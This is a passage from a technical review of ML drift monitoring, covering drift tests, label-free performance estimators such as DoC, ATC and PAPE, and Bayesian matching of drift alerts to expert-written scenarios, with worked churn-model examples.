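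### From an expert's remark to a changed model

Somebody has to translate an expert's feedback into a technical change. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) reviews ways of doing this after a model has been trained, mainly for feedback from non-technical experts such as doctors, lawyers and social workers.

They start from how a model learns. Training chooses the parameters θ, the numbers inside the model, that make its total error on the training data as small as possible:

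θ̂ = argmin Σ L(x, y; θ), where θ ranges over Θ and the sum runs over all cases (x, y) in D.

D is the dataset. L is the loss function, which measures how wrong the model is about one case. Θ is the parameter space, the set of models that training can choose from. An engineer can act on feedback by changing D, L or Θ.

The feedback comes at two levels. Domain-level feedback is a general statement about how the model should behave, and observation-level feedback concerns particular cases. Combining these levels with the three kinds of update gives six categories.

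| Feedback | Change the dataset | Change the loss function | Change the parameter space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain level | The expert gives a rule, such as a negative label for everyone under 18, and the engineer uses it to label new data | The expert asks for equal treatment of two groups, and the engineer penalises differences | The expert adjusts the weights of a simple model directly |
| Observation level | A radiologist labels more X-ray images | The expert judges which pairs of people deserve similar treatment, and the engineer derives a penalty from the answers | The expert suggests a new feature that separates cases the model confuses |

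The same feedback can lead to any of the three updates. Suppose a public official says that a project serving more people should be more likely to receive funding. The engineer can add or remove training cases so that the data follow this pattern. The engineer can also add a penalty to the loss function, L′ = L + λR, where R measures how badly a model breaks the pattern and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Or the engineer can allow only models in which the predicted chance of funding never falls as the population served rises. Chen and colleagues found little guidance on which update suits which kind of feedback.

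Some remarks from domain experts do not lead directly to a model update. In one example, a lawyer reviewing a model that predicts reoffending has only "a general sense of what the model should not do". The engineer could ask the lawyer to compare pairs of cases, then infer a rule from the answers. If the model is simple enough, the engineer could instead let the lawyer edit it.

Chen and colleagues' main finding is that researchers have given too little thought to non-technical experts. Methods for changing data and loss functions in response to feedback are common, but their developers seldom obtained that feedback from such experts. Chen and colleagues suggest that a general property of a model is harder to show an expert than a single case, and that experts may struggle to express what they want mathematically. Lawyers and regulators may also lack the time to label large amounts of data.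 They add that monitoring dashboards seldom give experts an adequate way to express their preferences or help engineers act on them.

This supports the 2024 claim from a separate group of researchers. That group also collected papers without a systematic search, by following references, and describes its coverage as non-exhaustive. It looked at improving models in general, and responding to drift is only one part of that.

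When the marketer reports the rival's campaign, for example, they are describing a change in the world and may have no opinion on how the model should behave. Once outcomes from after the campaign are available, the engineer can turn the report into a dataset update by giving recent customers more weight. But if the marketer says that page visits fell only because of a holiday week, the engineer should leave the model alone, and none of the six categories covers that decision.

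## The case for monitoring without experts

The main alternative to involving experts is software good enough that engineers rarely need to ask them. The strongest argument for it is scale. A company that runs 200 models with 50 features each needs 10,000 checks a day to cover every feature once, which a computer can do overnight but no team of marketers could. Software also applies the same threshold at all hours. It keeps working after the person who set it up has left, although engineers told Shankar and colleagues that the reason for a threshold may be lost when that person leaves.

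Human judgement is expensive at scale. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, give the example of a model that detects hate speech among 500 million tweets a day. Labelling just 0.5% of them would cost about $50,000 a day and occupy 350 crowd workers for 12 hours. A fraud analyst's time costs more than a crowd worker's.

Researchers have also run thousands of tests to measure how far off automatic methods are. The four studies of practitioners did not measure how accurate experts' explanations were. An engineer who relies on a well-tested estimator at least has some idea of its usual error.

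Monitoring without any experts would require software to detect a change, estimate the harm and identify the cause. Methods exist for each task, and those for estimating harm and identifying the cause depend on assumptions about what has stayed the same.

### Testing whether the data have changed

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. For a single feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test computes

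Z = max |F_ref(z) − F_live(z)| over all values z.

F_ref(z) is the share of reference cases with a value of at most z, and F_live(z) is the same share among live cases. If 40% of the reference customers visited at most three pages and 55% of this week's customers did, the gap at three pages is 0.15. The test turns the largest gap across all values of z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. Software raises an alert when the p-value falls below a chosen level, often 0.05.

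At a significance level of 0.05, testing 50 features would produce two or three false alerts per round on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of features, so a feature triggers an alert only if its p-value is below 0.05/50 = 0.001.

Testing features one by one can miss a change in how they combine. For example, young customers might start to visit rarely and older ones often, while the overall distributions of age and visit frequency stay the same. Two other tests compare the reference and live sets on all features together. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the similarity of cases within each set with their similarity across the two sets. A domain classifier is a second model trained to tell reference cases from live ones. If it does better than chance on cases it was not trained on, the two sets differ.

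*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these tests on two collections of small images altered with noise, rotations and other changes. Testing the model's own output, the probabilities it gives to each possible answer, worked best. It detected 47% of the simulated changes with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. Tests on the raw pixels detected 36% and 72%, and the domain classifier 21% and 67%. Large changes were easier to detect than small ones: 100 images were enough to detect 82% of the large changes, but 10,000 images revealed only 54% of the small ones. These results support monitoring the distribution of predictions, which most teams in the 2025 focus groups already did.

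Some of the changes that the tests detected were harmless. In one experiment, the reference photographs showed objects from one side and the live photographs showed them from the other. The tests detected a clear difference, but the model's accuracy did not fall. The researchers even found a harmless difference (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is supposed to be split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

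Such alerts become more common as data grows. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 0.05 level with 1,000 customers in each set, but 0.6 points is enough with 100,000. A company with many customers will therefore get alerts about differences too small to matter.

Rabanser and colleagues also proposed a way to check for harm. The domain classifier picks out the live cases that look least like the reference data, someone supplies their true labels, and the engineer measures the model's accuracy on them. This gave a good approximation with labels for only one in a hundred to one in a thousand cases. But it depends on someone being able to provide those labels, which the researchers call a strong assumption. Anyone can quickly label a photograph of a dog, but even the marketer can't know whether a customer will leave next month, so for churn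 this check has to wait for the outcomes.

### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

A p-value says nothing about how many predictions are wrong. Performance estimation gives engineers a figure they can act on, such as an accuracy of 83%. The simplest methods use a model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the answer it chooses. A model is calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence suggests, for instance in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.8. For a calibrated model, average confidence over n live cases is an estimate of accuracy:

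AC = (1/n) Σ max f(x), where f(x) lists the probabilities of the possible answers for case x.

Models often stay too confident on unfamiliar data, which makes this estimate too high. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, therefore used only the difference of confidences (DoC) between the two sets:

estimated live accuracy = reference accuracy − (AC_ref − AC_live).

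Suppose a model was 90% accurate on the reference data with an average confidence of 94%, and its average confidence is now 87%. Using average confidence alone, the estimate of its current accuracy is 87%. DoC subtracts the 7-point fall in confidence from the reference accuracy, which gives 83%. The researchers also fitted a regression on artificially altered images to learn how much accuracy drops when confidence falls by a given amount.

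They tested this on 12 image-recognition models and several new collections of images, including sketches and video frames. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using average confidence reduced the error to 9.2 points, and using DoC with the regression reduced it to 5.0. Standard measures of the distance between two distributions did no better than average confidence, which is another reason not to treat a large drift score as a large loss of accuracy. DoC's error was still 39 points on photographs that other researchers had collected because image classifiers misclassify them.

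*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC sets a threshold t so that the share of reference cases with confidence below t equals the model's error rate on those cases. It then estimates the error rate on live cases as the share of them below t. For example, if a model was wrong about 10% of reference cases, and 10% of all reference cases had a confidence below 0.65, then t is 0.65. If 16% of this week's cases fall below t, the estimated error rate is 16%.

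The table shows average errors, in percentage points of accuracy, from their experiments with models calibrated on reference data. The ATC errors are for the version that uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, instead of confidence.

| Live data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
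| Living things of the same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things of new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects of new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC was by far the best method, but its estimates were still off by 11 and 18 points when the live data contained kinds of examples that were absent from training. Similarly, when a shop opens in a new country, its model may be confident but wrong about the new customers. ATC would then overestimate the model's accuracy, and the company would get no warning of the problem.

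### Weighting old cases to resemble new ones

Importance weighting uses the reference labels directly. Each reference case x receives a weight

w(x) = P_live(x) / P_ref(x),

so that kinds of case that have become more common count for more. The estimated accuracy is (1/n) Σ w(x)·r(x), where n is the number of reference cases and r(x) is 1 if the model was right about the case and 0 if it was wrong.

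Suppose a shop has a model that predicts that inactive customers will leave and active ones will stay. Inactive customers made up 20% of the 1,000 customers in the reference data, and this month they make up 40% of customers.

| Customers | In reference data | Model was right about | Weight | Weighted number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 800 | 760 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 | 570 |
| Inactive | 200 | 120 | 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 | 240 |

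The model's reference accuracy was 880/1,000 = 88%. Its estimated accuracy is now 810/1,000 = 81%, because a larger share of the customers are the kind it predicts less accurately. The shop can make this estimate without waiting a month to see who leaves.

The calculation assumes that active and inactive customers each leave as often as before, so that only P(X) has changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift. But other events could produce the same visit data.

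| What happened | Leavers per 1,000 live customers | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of customers changed, and each kind leaves as often as before | 270 | 81% |
| More customers are leaving, and leavers and stayers each visit as much as before | about 465 | about 83% |
| The mix changed, and a rival now attracts 20% of active customers instead of 5% | 360 | 72% |

The second row is an example of label shift, in which P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. In the reference data, 75% of leavers and about 10% of stayers were inactive, so a live population with 40% inactive customers must contain about 465 leavers per 1,000. Importance weighting can also correct for label shift, with weights for outcomes instead of features, but the engineer has to know that the change is of this kind.

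Garg and colleagues proved that labelled reference data and unlabelled live data determine a model's accuracy on the live data only if some further assumption also determines P(Y|X) there. No estimator can therefore work for every kind of change. The right assumption depends on facts that are not in the data, such as whether a rival is advertising. A company that installs an automatic estimator is therefore making an assumption about its customers, even if no marketer helped choose it.

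### Recent results on tables of features

Most of the early tests used images. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) uses tables of features, the kind of data in churn and credit models. Its method is called probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE). The paper appeared in the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Three of its four authors work for NannyML, which develops monitoring software.

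PAPE combines importance weighting with calibration. With many features, an engineer cannot count how common each kind of case is, so a domain classifier estimates the weights. If h(x) is the probability it gives that case x is a live one, then

w(x) = (n_ref / n_live) · h(x) / (1 − h(x)),

where n_ref and n_live are the sizes of the two sets. In the shop example with 1,000 customers in each set, 400 of the 600 inactive customers are live ones. A good classifier would therefore give h = 2/3 for an inactive customer, and the weight is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, as before.

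PAPE then uses the weighted reference cases to estimate how often the outcome occurs at each score. Without the weights, this calibration would fit last year's customers. The right probability for a score depends on the current mix of customers, since a score of 0.3 may cover some who leave 20% of the time and others who leave 40%. PAPE applies the corrected probabilities to the live cases and averages the probability that each prediction is right. Białek and colleagues prove that an accuracy estimate of this kind cannot be off by more than the calibration error that remains in the live data. The method does not change the monitored model, and it can also estimate other scores, such as F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of true cases found.

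For the main test, they used US census data from all 50 states and five prediction tasks, such as whether a person has a job. They trained five types of model on data from 2015, used 2016 as the reference and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018. After they removed unsuitable cases, 959 combinations of dataset and model remained, with 36,557 batches of 2,000 people. One computer ran all the computation in a little over 120 hours, so the cost of computing would not prevent a company from running such estimates on all its models.

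The table gives the average error in units of standard error, which is how much a score typically varies between random batches of 2,000. For a model with 85% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
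| DoC | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Calibrated confidence without weights | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Chance alone makes the accuracy of a batch differ from its expected value by about 0.8 standard errors on average. PAPE's error of 0.97 is therefore close to the best possible. Its advantage was largest when performance had changed a lot, which is when an estimate matters most. ATC, which had performed best on images in 2022, estimated accuracy barely better than assuming no change would have. It did worse than that assumption on the other two scores, which it was not designed to estimate.

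A company should not pick an estimator by its rank on somebody else's data. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on synthetic data in which average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

The census test also suits PAPE, because the relation between a person's characteristics and their employment probably changed little in two years. Białek and colleagues ran a second test on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark in which P(Y|X) may change. PAPE was again the best method for all three scores, but its error for accuracy was 1.52, compared with 2.11 for assuming no change. This was further from the ideal than its result on the census data, but PAPE was still useful.

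They state that PAPE "will not work under concept shift", their term for concept drift. It also has no defined weight for a kind of customer that never appears in the reference data, and it needs more labelled cases as the number of features grows. All the methods they compared became less accurate on smaller batches. These tests used stored data, as did most of the evaluations that Naveed and colleagues found.

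### Tracing a loss to particular features

An engineer with a performance estimate of 81% knows how bad the problem is but not where to look. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called explanatory performance estimation (XPE). In one of its examples, specks of dirt on a camera lens change several parts of the image, but only some of those parts affect the model's answers.

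XPE relies on optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Here it matches live cases with reference cases. Writing π(x_s, x_t) for the amount of matching between reference case x_s and live case x_t, the method chooses

π̂ = argmin Σ c(x_s, x_t) · π(x_s, x_t),

where every case must be fully matched and c is usually the squared distance between the two cases. The best match for a live case serves as a guess at what it looked like before the change. XPE can then build hybrid cases in which only some features have their new values, and estimate the model's error on these hybrids.

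XPE uses Shapley values, from game theory, to divide the total effect fairly among the features. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the features could change. Suppose a churn model's estimated error is 10% with the old values of both features, 11% if only age changes, 16% if only page visits change and 19% if both change. Changing age adds 1 point when it goes first and 3 when it goes second, so its share is the average, 2 points. Changing page visits adds 6 or 8 points, so their share is 7. The two shares add up to the full rise of 9 points, and the engineer should look at page visits first because their share is larger.

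This is more informative than multiplying the drift in each feature by its general importance, because a model may cope well with a particular change in an important feature. Decker and colleagues report that XPE outperformed several other methods on image, audio and tabular data with simulated changes such as data quality problems and failing hardware. They also argue against methods that need a complete causal map of how the data are generated, since nobody can obtain one in practice.

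But XPE compares each live case with the label of a matched reference case, so it assumes that the change altered the features without altering the outcomes. Leest and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that a pipeline fault fits this assumption. A failed join, for example, makes an active customer look inactive without making the customer more likely to leave. When customers really become less active, more of them will probably leave, and the reference labels are then wrong. Importance weighting has the opposite weakness, because it treats customers who only appear inactive as if they really were. In an experiment by Leest and colleagues, each method failed under the kind of change it was not designed for.

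XPE also does not fully explain the error. It can attribute 7 points of it to page visits but cannot identify the rival's campaign as the cause. Decker and colleagues say their framework guides experts towards likely causes, so even this automatic method is partly a tool for experts.

### Do these methods overlook concept drift?

In 2024, Leest and colleagues claimed that five papers overlook concept drift. The five include papers by Guillory and colleagues, Garg and colleagues, and Sethi and Kantardzic, but the criticism fits some of these better than others.

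This limitation applies most to DoC, the method of Guillory and colleagues, because it uses only the model's confidence, which stays the same when the correct answer for a given case changes. They tested DoC on images, where this hardly matters because a photograph of a cat will still show a cat next year. With customer data, the correct prediction for the same profile can change after a rival's campaign.

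The charge of overlooking concept drift is true of ATC but unfair to Garg and colleagues, who developed it. They proved that no method can estimate accuracy if P(Y|X) can change in any way, and they wrote that their own method must fail on some changes. Białek and colleagues, whose paper is not among the five, are just as open about PAPE's limits.

Some estimators allow P(Y|X) to change in a restricted way. Under label shift, for example, an inactive customer becomes more likely to leave, which is concept drift by the usual definition. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes a more general model called sparse joint shift, in which the outcome and a few features change together while the way the other features depend on them stays fixed. Label shift is a special case of this model, but the model's assumption still has to hold for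 the estimate to be right.

Sethi and Kantardzic are the clearest exception, because their stated aim was to detect concept drift without labels. They argue that the same change in the data can ruin one model and leave another unaffected if the two rely on different features. A test of the data alone cannot distinguish these cases, so it raises many false alarms. In security applications, an attacker could exploit an oversensitive detector to make a company waste money on labels.

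Their method, margin density drift detection (MD3), tracks the share of cases a model is unsure about. A support vector machine, for example, separates two classes with a boundary, placed so that the band around it, called the margin, is as wide as possible while containing few training cases. The margin density is the share of all cases that fall inside this band. For models without such a band, MD3 trains a group of models on different subsets of the features and treats the region where the group is unsure as the margin.

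Suppose 8% of cases were in the margin during the reference period and 20% are this week. Many customers now resemble neither the typical leaver nor the typical stayer, so the old boundary may no longer separate the two groups. MD3 signals possible drift, and the company can then pay for some labels to confirm it. Sethi and Kantardzic tested the method on six datasets to which they had added drift and four from cybersecurity. They report that it raised far fewer false alarms than detectors that monitor only the features, and that its results were comparable to those of a detector with access to every label. MD3 therefore requires human help less often, but people still confirm the drift and supply the labels for retraining.

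MD3 can detect concept drift only if the drift also moves cases into or out of the margin. For a fixed model, margin density depends only on P(X), so it would be the same in all three situations in the table of leavers above, although the model's accuracy ranges from 72% to 83%. The same is true of every drift test and estimator in this section that works from unlabelled live data.

If young customers visit less often after the rival's campaign, they may move towards the boundary, and the rise in margin density would lead the shop to ask for labels. A holiday week that lowers visits could lead to the same request. If the young customers kept browsing the shop to compare prices until the day they left, the margin density would not change.

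## Recording expert knowledge as expected events

A drift test gives the same result whether a rival's campaign or a holiday week lowered page visits, but a marketer may know weeks ahead that either is coming. If engineers collect this knowledge early, software can compare it with the live data when an alert arrives. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for doing this. It is the conference version of the paper that introduced the two campaigns.

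The method stores expert knowledge as scenarios. In each one, an expert writes down an event that could harm a model and the effect they expect it to have on the features. The expert can make a different assumption about P(Y|X) for each event, whereas an automatic estimator uses the same assumption for every change.

### Collecting scenarios

Knowledge of possible events is spread across marketing, product development, business strategy and data engineering, so machine learning engineers have to ask people in those areas. Leest and colleagues suggest interviews, focus groups and observing people at work, which software developers already use to find out what a new system must do. They planned to refine the method in workshops with practitioners, and they say the best way to extract this knowledge is an open question.

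In their later survey of context in monitoring, Leest and colleagues give an invented example of such a conversation. A team asks which scenarios could challenge the assumptions of its churn model, and a business analyst expects competitors to do more marketing next quarter. The team records this event together with its likely sign, a fall in user activity.

Engineers can also find scenarios through retrospective analysis, by checking whether past drops in the model's performance coincided with feature drift. For example, an engineer working alone might find that accuracy fell every November for three years, each time with a rise in first-time customers. A marketer could then explain that the pattern comes from the yearly sale.

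A scenario found this way is better supported than one from an interview, because past labels show that the model did worse and past data show how the features moved. But the analysis needs labels, and it finds only events that have already happened, so it would miss the rival's new product line.

### The fields of a scenario

The engineer enters each scenario in a standard format. The table shows its fields, with invented entries for the rival's campaign.

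| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ML model | The model's name and version | Churn model, version 4 |
| Scenario description | The event and its context | A rival advertises a new product line to people under 25 |
| Bayesian model | The expected distribution of the affected features, and the expert's uncertainty | Mean weekly visits by customers under 25 fall to 3, with a spread of 0.5 |
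| Scenario understanding | The drift's severity, speed, duration and recurrence, and how likely the event is (low, moderate or high) | Severe, abrupt, lasting and not recurring; moderate likelihood |
| Scenario response (optional) | What to do if the event occurs | Use a simpler model, then retrain when labels arrive |

The Bayesian model needs the most explanation. A Bayesian model describes uncertainty about an unknown number as a probability distribution. For each parameter θ of a feature, such as its mean, the expert gives

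θ = Dist(location, spread),

where the location is the expert's best estimate and the spread is the expert's uncertainty about it. In the paper's example, an expert is very sure that a marketing campaign will bring the mean customer age to 18, and the engineer enters a normal distribution with location 18 and spread 1. This means that the expert is about 95% sure the mean will be between 16 and 20. The spread does not describe how much customers differ in age.

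Experts can express an estimate in several ways. They can choose a uniform distribution if, for example, every mean between 16 and 20 seems equally likely to them. They can give a change relative to the training data, which is easier for a marketer who expects a fifth fewer visits but does not know the usual number. They can also limit an estimate of page visits to a subgroup, such as young customers.

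Only the Bayesian model and the likelihood help match a scenario to an alert. The severity, speed, duration and recurrence help the engineer choose a response afterwards. It makes sense to record harmless events too, such as the shop's own campaign, because if the list contained only harmful events, the best match for any alert would be harmful.

### Matching an alert to a scenario

Matching begins when a test detects feature drift. The software takes the most recent window of data, D, and treats each scenario M as a hypothesis about what happened. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a scenario, meaning its probability given the data, is

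P(M|D) ∝ P(M) · P(D|M).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(M) is the probability of the scenario before anyone looks at the data. It comes from the expert's rating of low, moderate or high, which the software converts into numbers that add up to 1. By default, all scenarios are equally likely.

P(D|M) is the marginal likelihood, which measures how well the scenario predicted the data:

P(D|M) = ∫ P(D|θ, M) · P(θ|M) dθ.

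Here θ stands for all the parameters that the expert estimated. The formula weights the probability of the data given each value of θ by how plausible the expert considered that value, and the integral adds up the results. A scenario scores well if the data are probable under the values that the expert considered plausible.

This integral is usually impractical to solve exactly, so Leest and colleagues offer two approximations. Markov chain Monte Carlo estimates it from many random draws, which takes a lot of computing. The second approximation needs less computing because it assumes that the features are barely correlated, treats each one separately and multiplies the results. It uses conjugate priors, which are distributions chosen so that the integral for a single feature has a simple formula.

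The software then compares each scenario with a reference model, which describes the features as they were in the training data. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods:

BF = P(D|M) / P(D|M_ref).

A Bayes factor of 12 means that the data are 12 times as probable under the scenario as under the reference model. The on-call engineer sees the name of each scenario with its Bayes factor. The company can also set a threshold above which the software automatically carries out the top-ranked scenario's response.

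### A worked example

In a constructed example that is not from the paper, the ages of a shop's customers have a standard deviation of 10. A window holds 100 customers, so its mean age has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1. In the reference model, the mean is 35 with a spread of 1. After a campaign aimed at young people, the observed mean is 31.5.

With normal distributions, the marginal likelihood of an estimate with location μ and spread s is the height at 31.5 of a normal curve with mean μ and variance s² + 1. The s² comes from the expert's uncertainty, and the 1 comes from sampling error. The table compares three estimates that an expert might have given for this campaign.

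| Estimated mean age | Stated spread | Marginal likelihood | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (reference model) | 1 | 0.013 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.16 | about 12 |
| 26 | 0.5 | 0.000002 | about 0.00015 |
| 26 | 5 | 0.044 | about 3.3 |

An expert who predicted an age of 30 was off by only 1.5 years, so the data clearly match the prediction. If the expert predicted 26, an error of 5.5 years, the result depends on the spread they gave to express their uncertainty. With a spread of 0.5, the data are more than 6,000 times as probable under "nothing has changed" as under the campaign, even though the campaign happened and moved the age in the direction the expert predicted. With a spread of 5, the same data are weak evidence for the campaign.

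Experts should therefore state a spread about as large as their usual error. Too small a spread can make the software reject a true scenario, while too large a spread does much less harm. If the observed mean had been exactly 26, the marginal likelihood with a spread of 0.5 would have been only 4.6 times as high as with a spread of 5. But no spread can fully make up for a poor estimate. With an observed mean of 31.5, an estimate of 26 would have a Bayes factor of at most 3.3, whatever the spread.

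A Bayes factor of 12 in favour of the campaign multiplies its prior odds by 12. If "no change" was ten times as likely as the campaign beforehand, the odds are now about 1.2 to 1 in favour of the campaign, or 55%, not 12 to 1. The result therefore depends on the expert's rating of the event's likelihood, and a three-point scale is too coarse to express this well. If low, moderate and high counted as 1, 2 and 3, a yearly sale would start with at most three times the weight of a strike that happens once in 20 years.

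### Tests of the method

Leest and colleagues tested the matching step on simulated scenarios with a Bayes factor threshold of 5, varying the relative error and stated uncertainty of the estimates. Matching was generally most accurate when an estimate was close to the true value and had low stated uncertainty. Scenarios with larger errors could still be identified correctly if the stated uncertainty was high.

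This agrees with the worked example, although an estimate of 26 with a spread of 5 stays below the threshold there because the drift is small. If the observed mean had been 28, the same estimate would have had a Bayes factor of about 54,000, because a mean of 28 is almost impossible under the reference model.

The simulation shows how accuracy depends on the quality of the estimates, but it does not measure how good a marketer's estimates are, so its results cannot be used to predict how often the method would identify the right event in a real shop. Leest and colleagues left three questions for later research: whether experts can describe events in enough detail, whether matching is accurate enough, and whether engineers find the method helpful and improve business results with it.

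No field evaluation seems to have followed. A list of the first author's publications at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam includes none, and the group's later papers instead cover the survey of context, the focus groups and a way of testing models under observed changes. In the survey, Leest and colleagues say that nobody has yet evaluated or compared how well the patterns they found, including scenarios, work. None of the teams in their focus groups used such a method in production.

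### Events missing from the list

Experts can describe only the events they think of. When something else happens, the software should report no match, but it may well name the wrong event. The Bayes factor compares a scenario with "no change", which is already a poor explanation after a drift alert. Almost any scenario that moves the feature in the observed direction can explain the data better.

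Suppose the mean age falls to 28 because the shop has started selling through an app for students, a change nobody had listed. The campaign scenario with an estimate of 26 and a spread of 5 still gets the Bayes factor of 54,000 mentioned above. If the company has automated its response to that scenario, the software will respond to a campaign that never took place.

One remedy, which is not part of the paper, is to add a catch-all scenario for unknown events, centred for example on the old mean of 35 with a spread of 10. The data are then only 2.3 times as probable under the campaign as under the catch-all, so the engineer has reason to keep looking. The catch-all also makes true matches look weaker. In the worked example, the good estimate of 30 has a Bayes factor of 12 against "no change" but only 4.3 against the catch-all, which is below the threshold of 5.

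Engineers can also add a missing event to the list after its first occurrence, through retrospective analysis. This helps with events that recur.

Another option is to watch for causes directly. Leest and colleagues (2026) contrast earlier testing methods, whose developers list possible failures at design time, with their own, which tests the effect of changes as they are observed in the running system. This suits a failed join or an outdated table, which the company's own systems can record, but a rival's campaign does not appear in the company's logs. One team in the 2025 focus groups wanted its monitoring to take account of social news to help explain why a metric was high.

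### Events that look alike

If two scenarios predict the same distribution of the features, their marginal likelihoods are equal whatever the data. Suppose a marketer expects page visits to fall by a fifth in a holiday week, and by the same amount during a rival's campaign. The ranking of the two events then depends only on how likely the marketer thought each one was in advance.

The expert can often separate such events by adding detail. A holiday lowers visits in every age group, while the rival's campaign mainly affects customers under 25, so estimates for each age group would differ between the two events. Dates also help, and Leest and colleagues suggest extending the method so that a scenario's likelihood depends on the time of year.

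The invented case in the 2025 survey shows how an engineer might use such detail. The number of discounts sent to customers rises 22% in a week, and marketing can't explain it. User activity has fallen, which raises the churn scores. The calendar shows no public holiday. The team's list of scenarios includes a competitor's campaign, which could lower activity among young adults. But activity has fallen equally in all segments, so the team rules out the campaign and checks the data pipeline. It finds that a software update has started to record the length of sessions in a new field, leaving the old field empty for about 35% of events, and the code that computes activity ignores those sessions.

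In this case, a person compared the written scenario with the data, without a Bayesian model. Automatic matching might have done worse, because a scenario that described only lower average activity would have matched the data. The software could then have responded to a competitor when the company needed to fix its code.

Such a mistake can be worse than ignoring the drift. Leest and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a churn model for a music streaming service. They either increased the share of less active users or set the activity of a random half of the users to zero, as a failed join might. An estimator that treats every change as a population change was off by 0.01 in F1 when users were less active, but by 0.16 after the failed join, where assuming no change would have been off by 0.09.

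Companies can reduce this risk by checking the pipeline before matching scenarios, or by writing scenarios for common pipeline faults. Leest and colleagues include data engineers among the experts they want to consult. But a scenario for a fault helps only if the fault affects the data differently from the real event, for example by causing a sudden rise in exact zeros.

### Features that move together

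The simpler approximation multiplies the results for separate features, which counts the same evidence twice if the features are correlated. For example, page visits and minutes spent on a website nearly always rise and fall together. If each gives a Bayes factor of 3.3, their product is about 11, which is above the threshold of 5. But the minutes add hardly any information once the visits are known, so the true figure is close to 3.3. The same error can give a true scenario too low a score if both features fit it slightly badly.

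Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this problem, because experts can describe several features with one joint distribution. Someone then has to estimate how strongly the features move together, which is harder for a marketer than estimating an average. The engineer could take the correlation from the reference data, as long as the event does not change it. A simpler solution is to include only one feature from each closely related group.

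### Keeping scenarios up to date

Scenarios go out of date as customers, products and models change. The format ties each scenario to a model version, so engineers have to review the list when they release a new version. Estimates relative to the training data need less correction than absolute ones. For example, if the usual number of visits doubles, an estimate of "a fifth fewer visits" may still be right, but "three visits a week" probably won't be.

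Leest and colleagues point out that their method allows an expert's estimate to be updated each time an event occurs, using Bayes' rule to combine it with the observed data. In the worked example, an observed mean of 31.5 changes the three estimates as follows.

| Original estimate | Updated estimate |
|---|---|
| 30 (spread 1) | 30.8 (spread 0.7) |
| 26 (spread 0.5) | 27.1 (spread 0.4) |
| 26 (spread 5) | 31.3 (spread 1.0) |

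The overconfident estimate hardly moves and its spread shrinks further, while the uncertain one is almost corrected after a single campaign. Experts therefore have another reason not to overstate their confidence. Somebody still has to confirm that the campaign caused the drift, so that the software doesn't update the scenario with data from a different event. The next campaign may also have a different effect, so a spread that shrinks after every update can become too small.

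The work grows with the number of models. A company with 200 models and ten scenarios for each has 2,000 scenarios to maintain. Models can share the description of an event, but each needs its own estimates if it uses different features. In their survey, Leest and colleagues accept that simpler rules of thumb may be enough in some settings and that companies should weigh the benefits of recording context against the effort.

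A company can also leave out the Bayesian models and keep only the text. Of the 94 studies in the survey, 11 describe the effects of events as probability distributions and six describe them in writing. *Expert Monitoring* is in both groups. The written descriptions serve as a "playbook" for engineers diagnosing a failure.

### Why a match does not measure concept drift

The Bayesian model in a scenario describes the features, and the window of live data contains no labels. A match therefore shows that the features look the way an expert said they would after a certain event. The claim that this event also changes P(Y|X) comes from the expert, who entered it in the scenario as the severity of the drift, and the software does not test it.

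In symbols, the probability of concept drift given the data is

P(drift|D) = Σ P(M|D) · P(drift|M),

where the sum runs over all the explanations considered, including "no change". The live data affect only P(M|D), the probability of each explanation. P(drift|M), the probability that the event makes the learned rule wrong, is the expert's belief.

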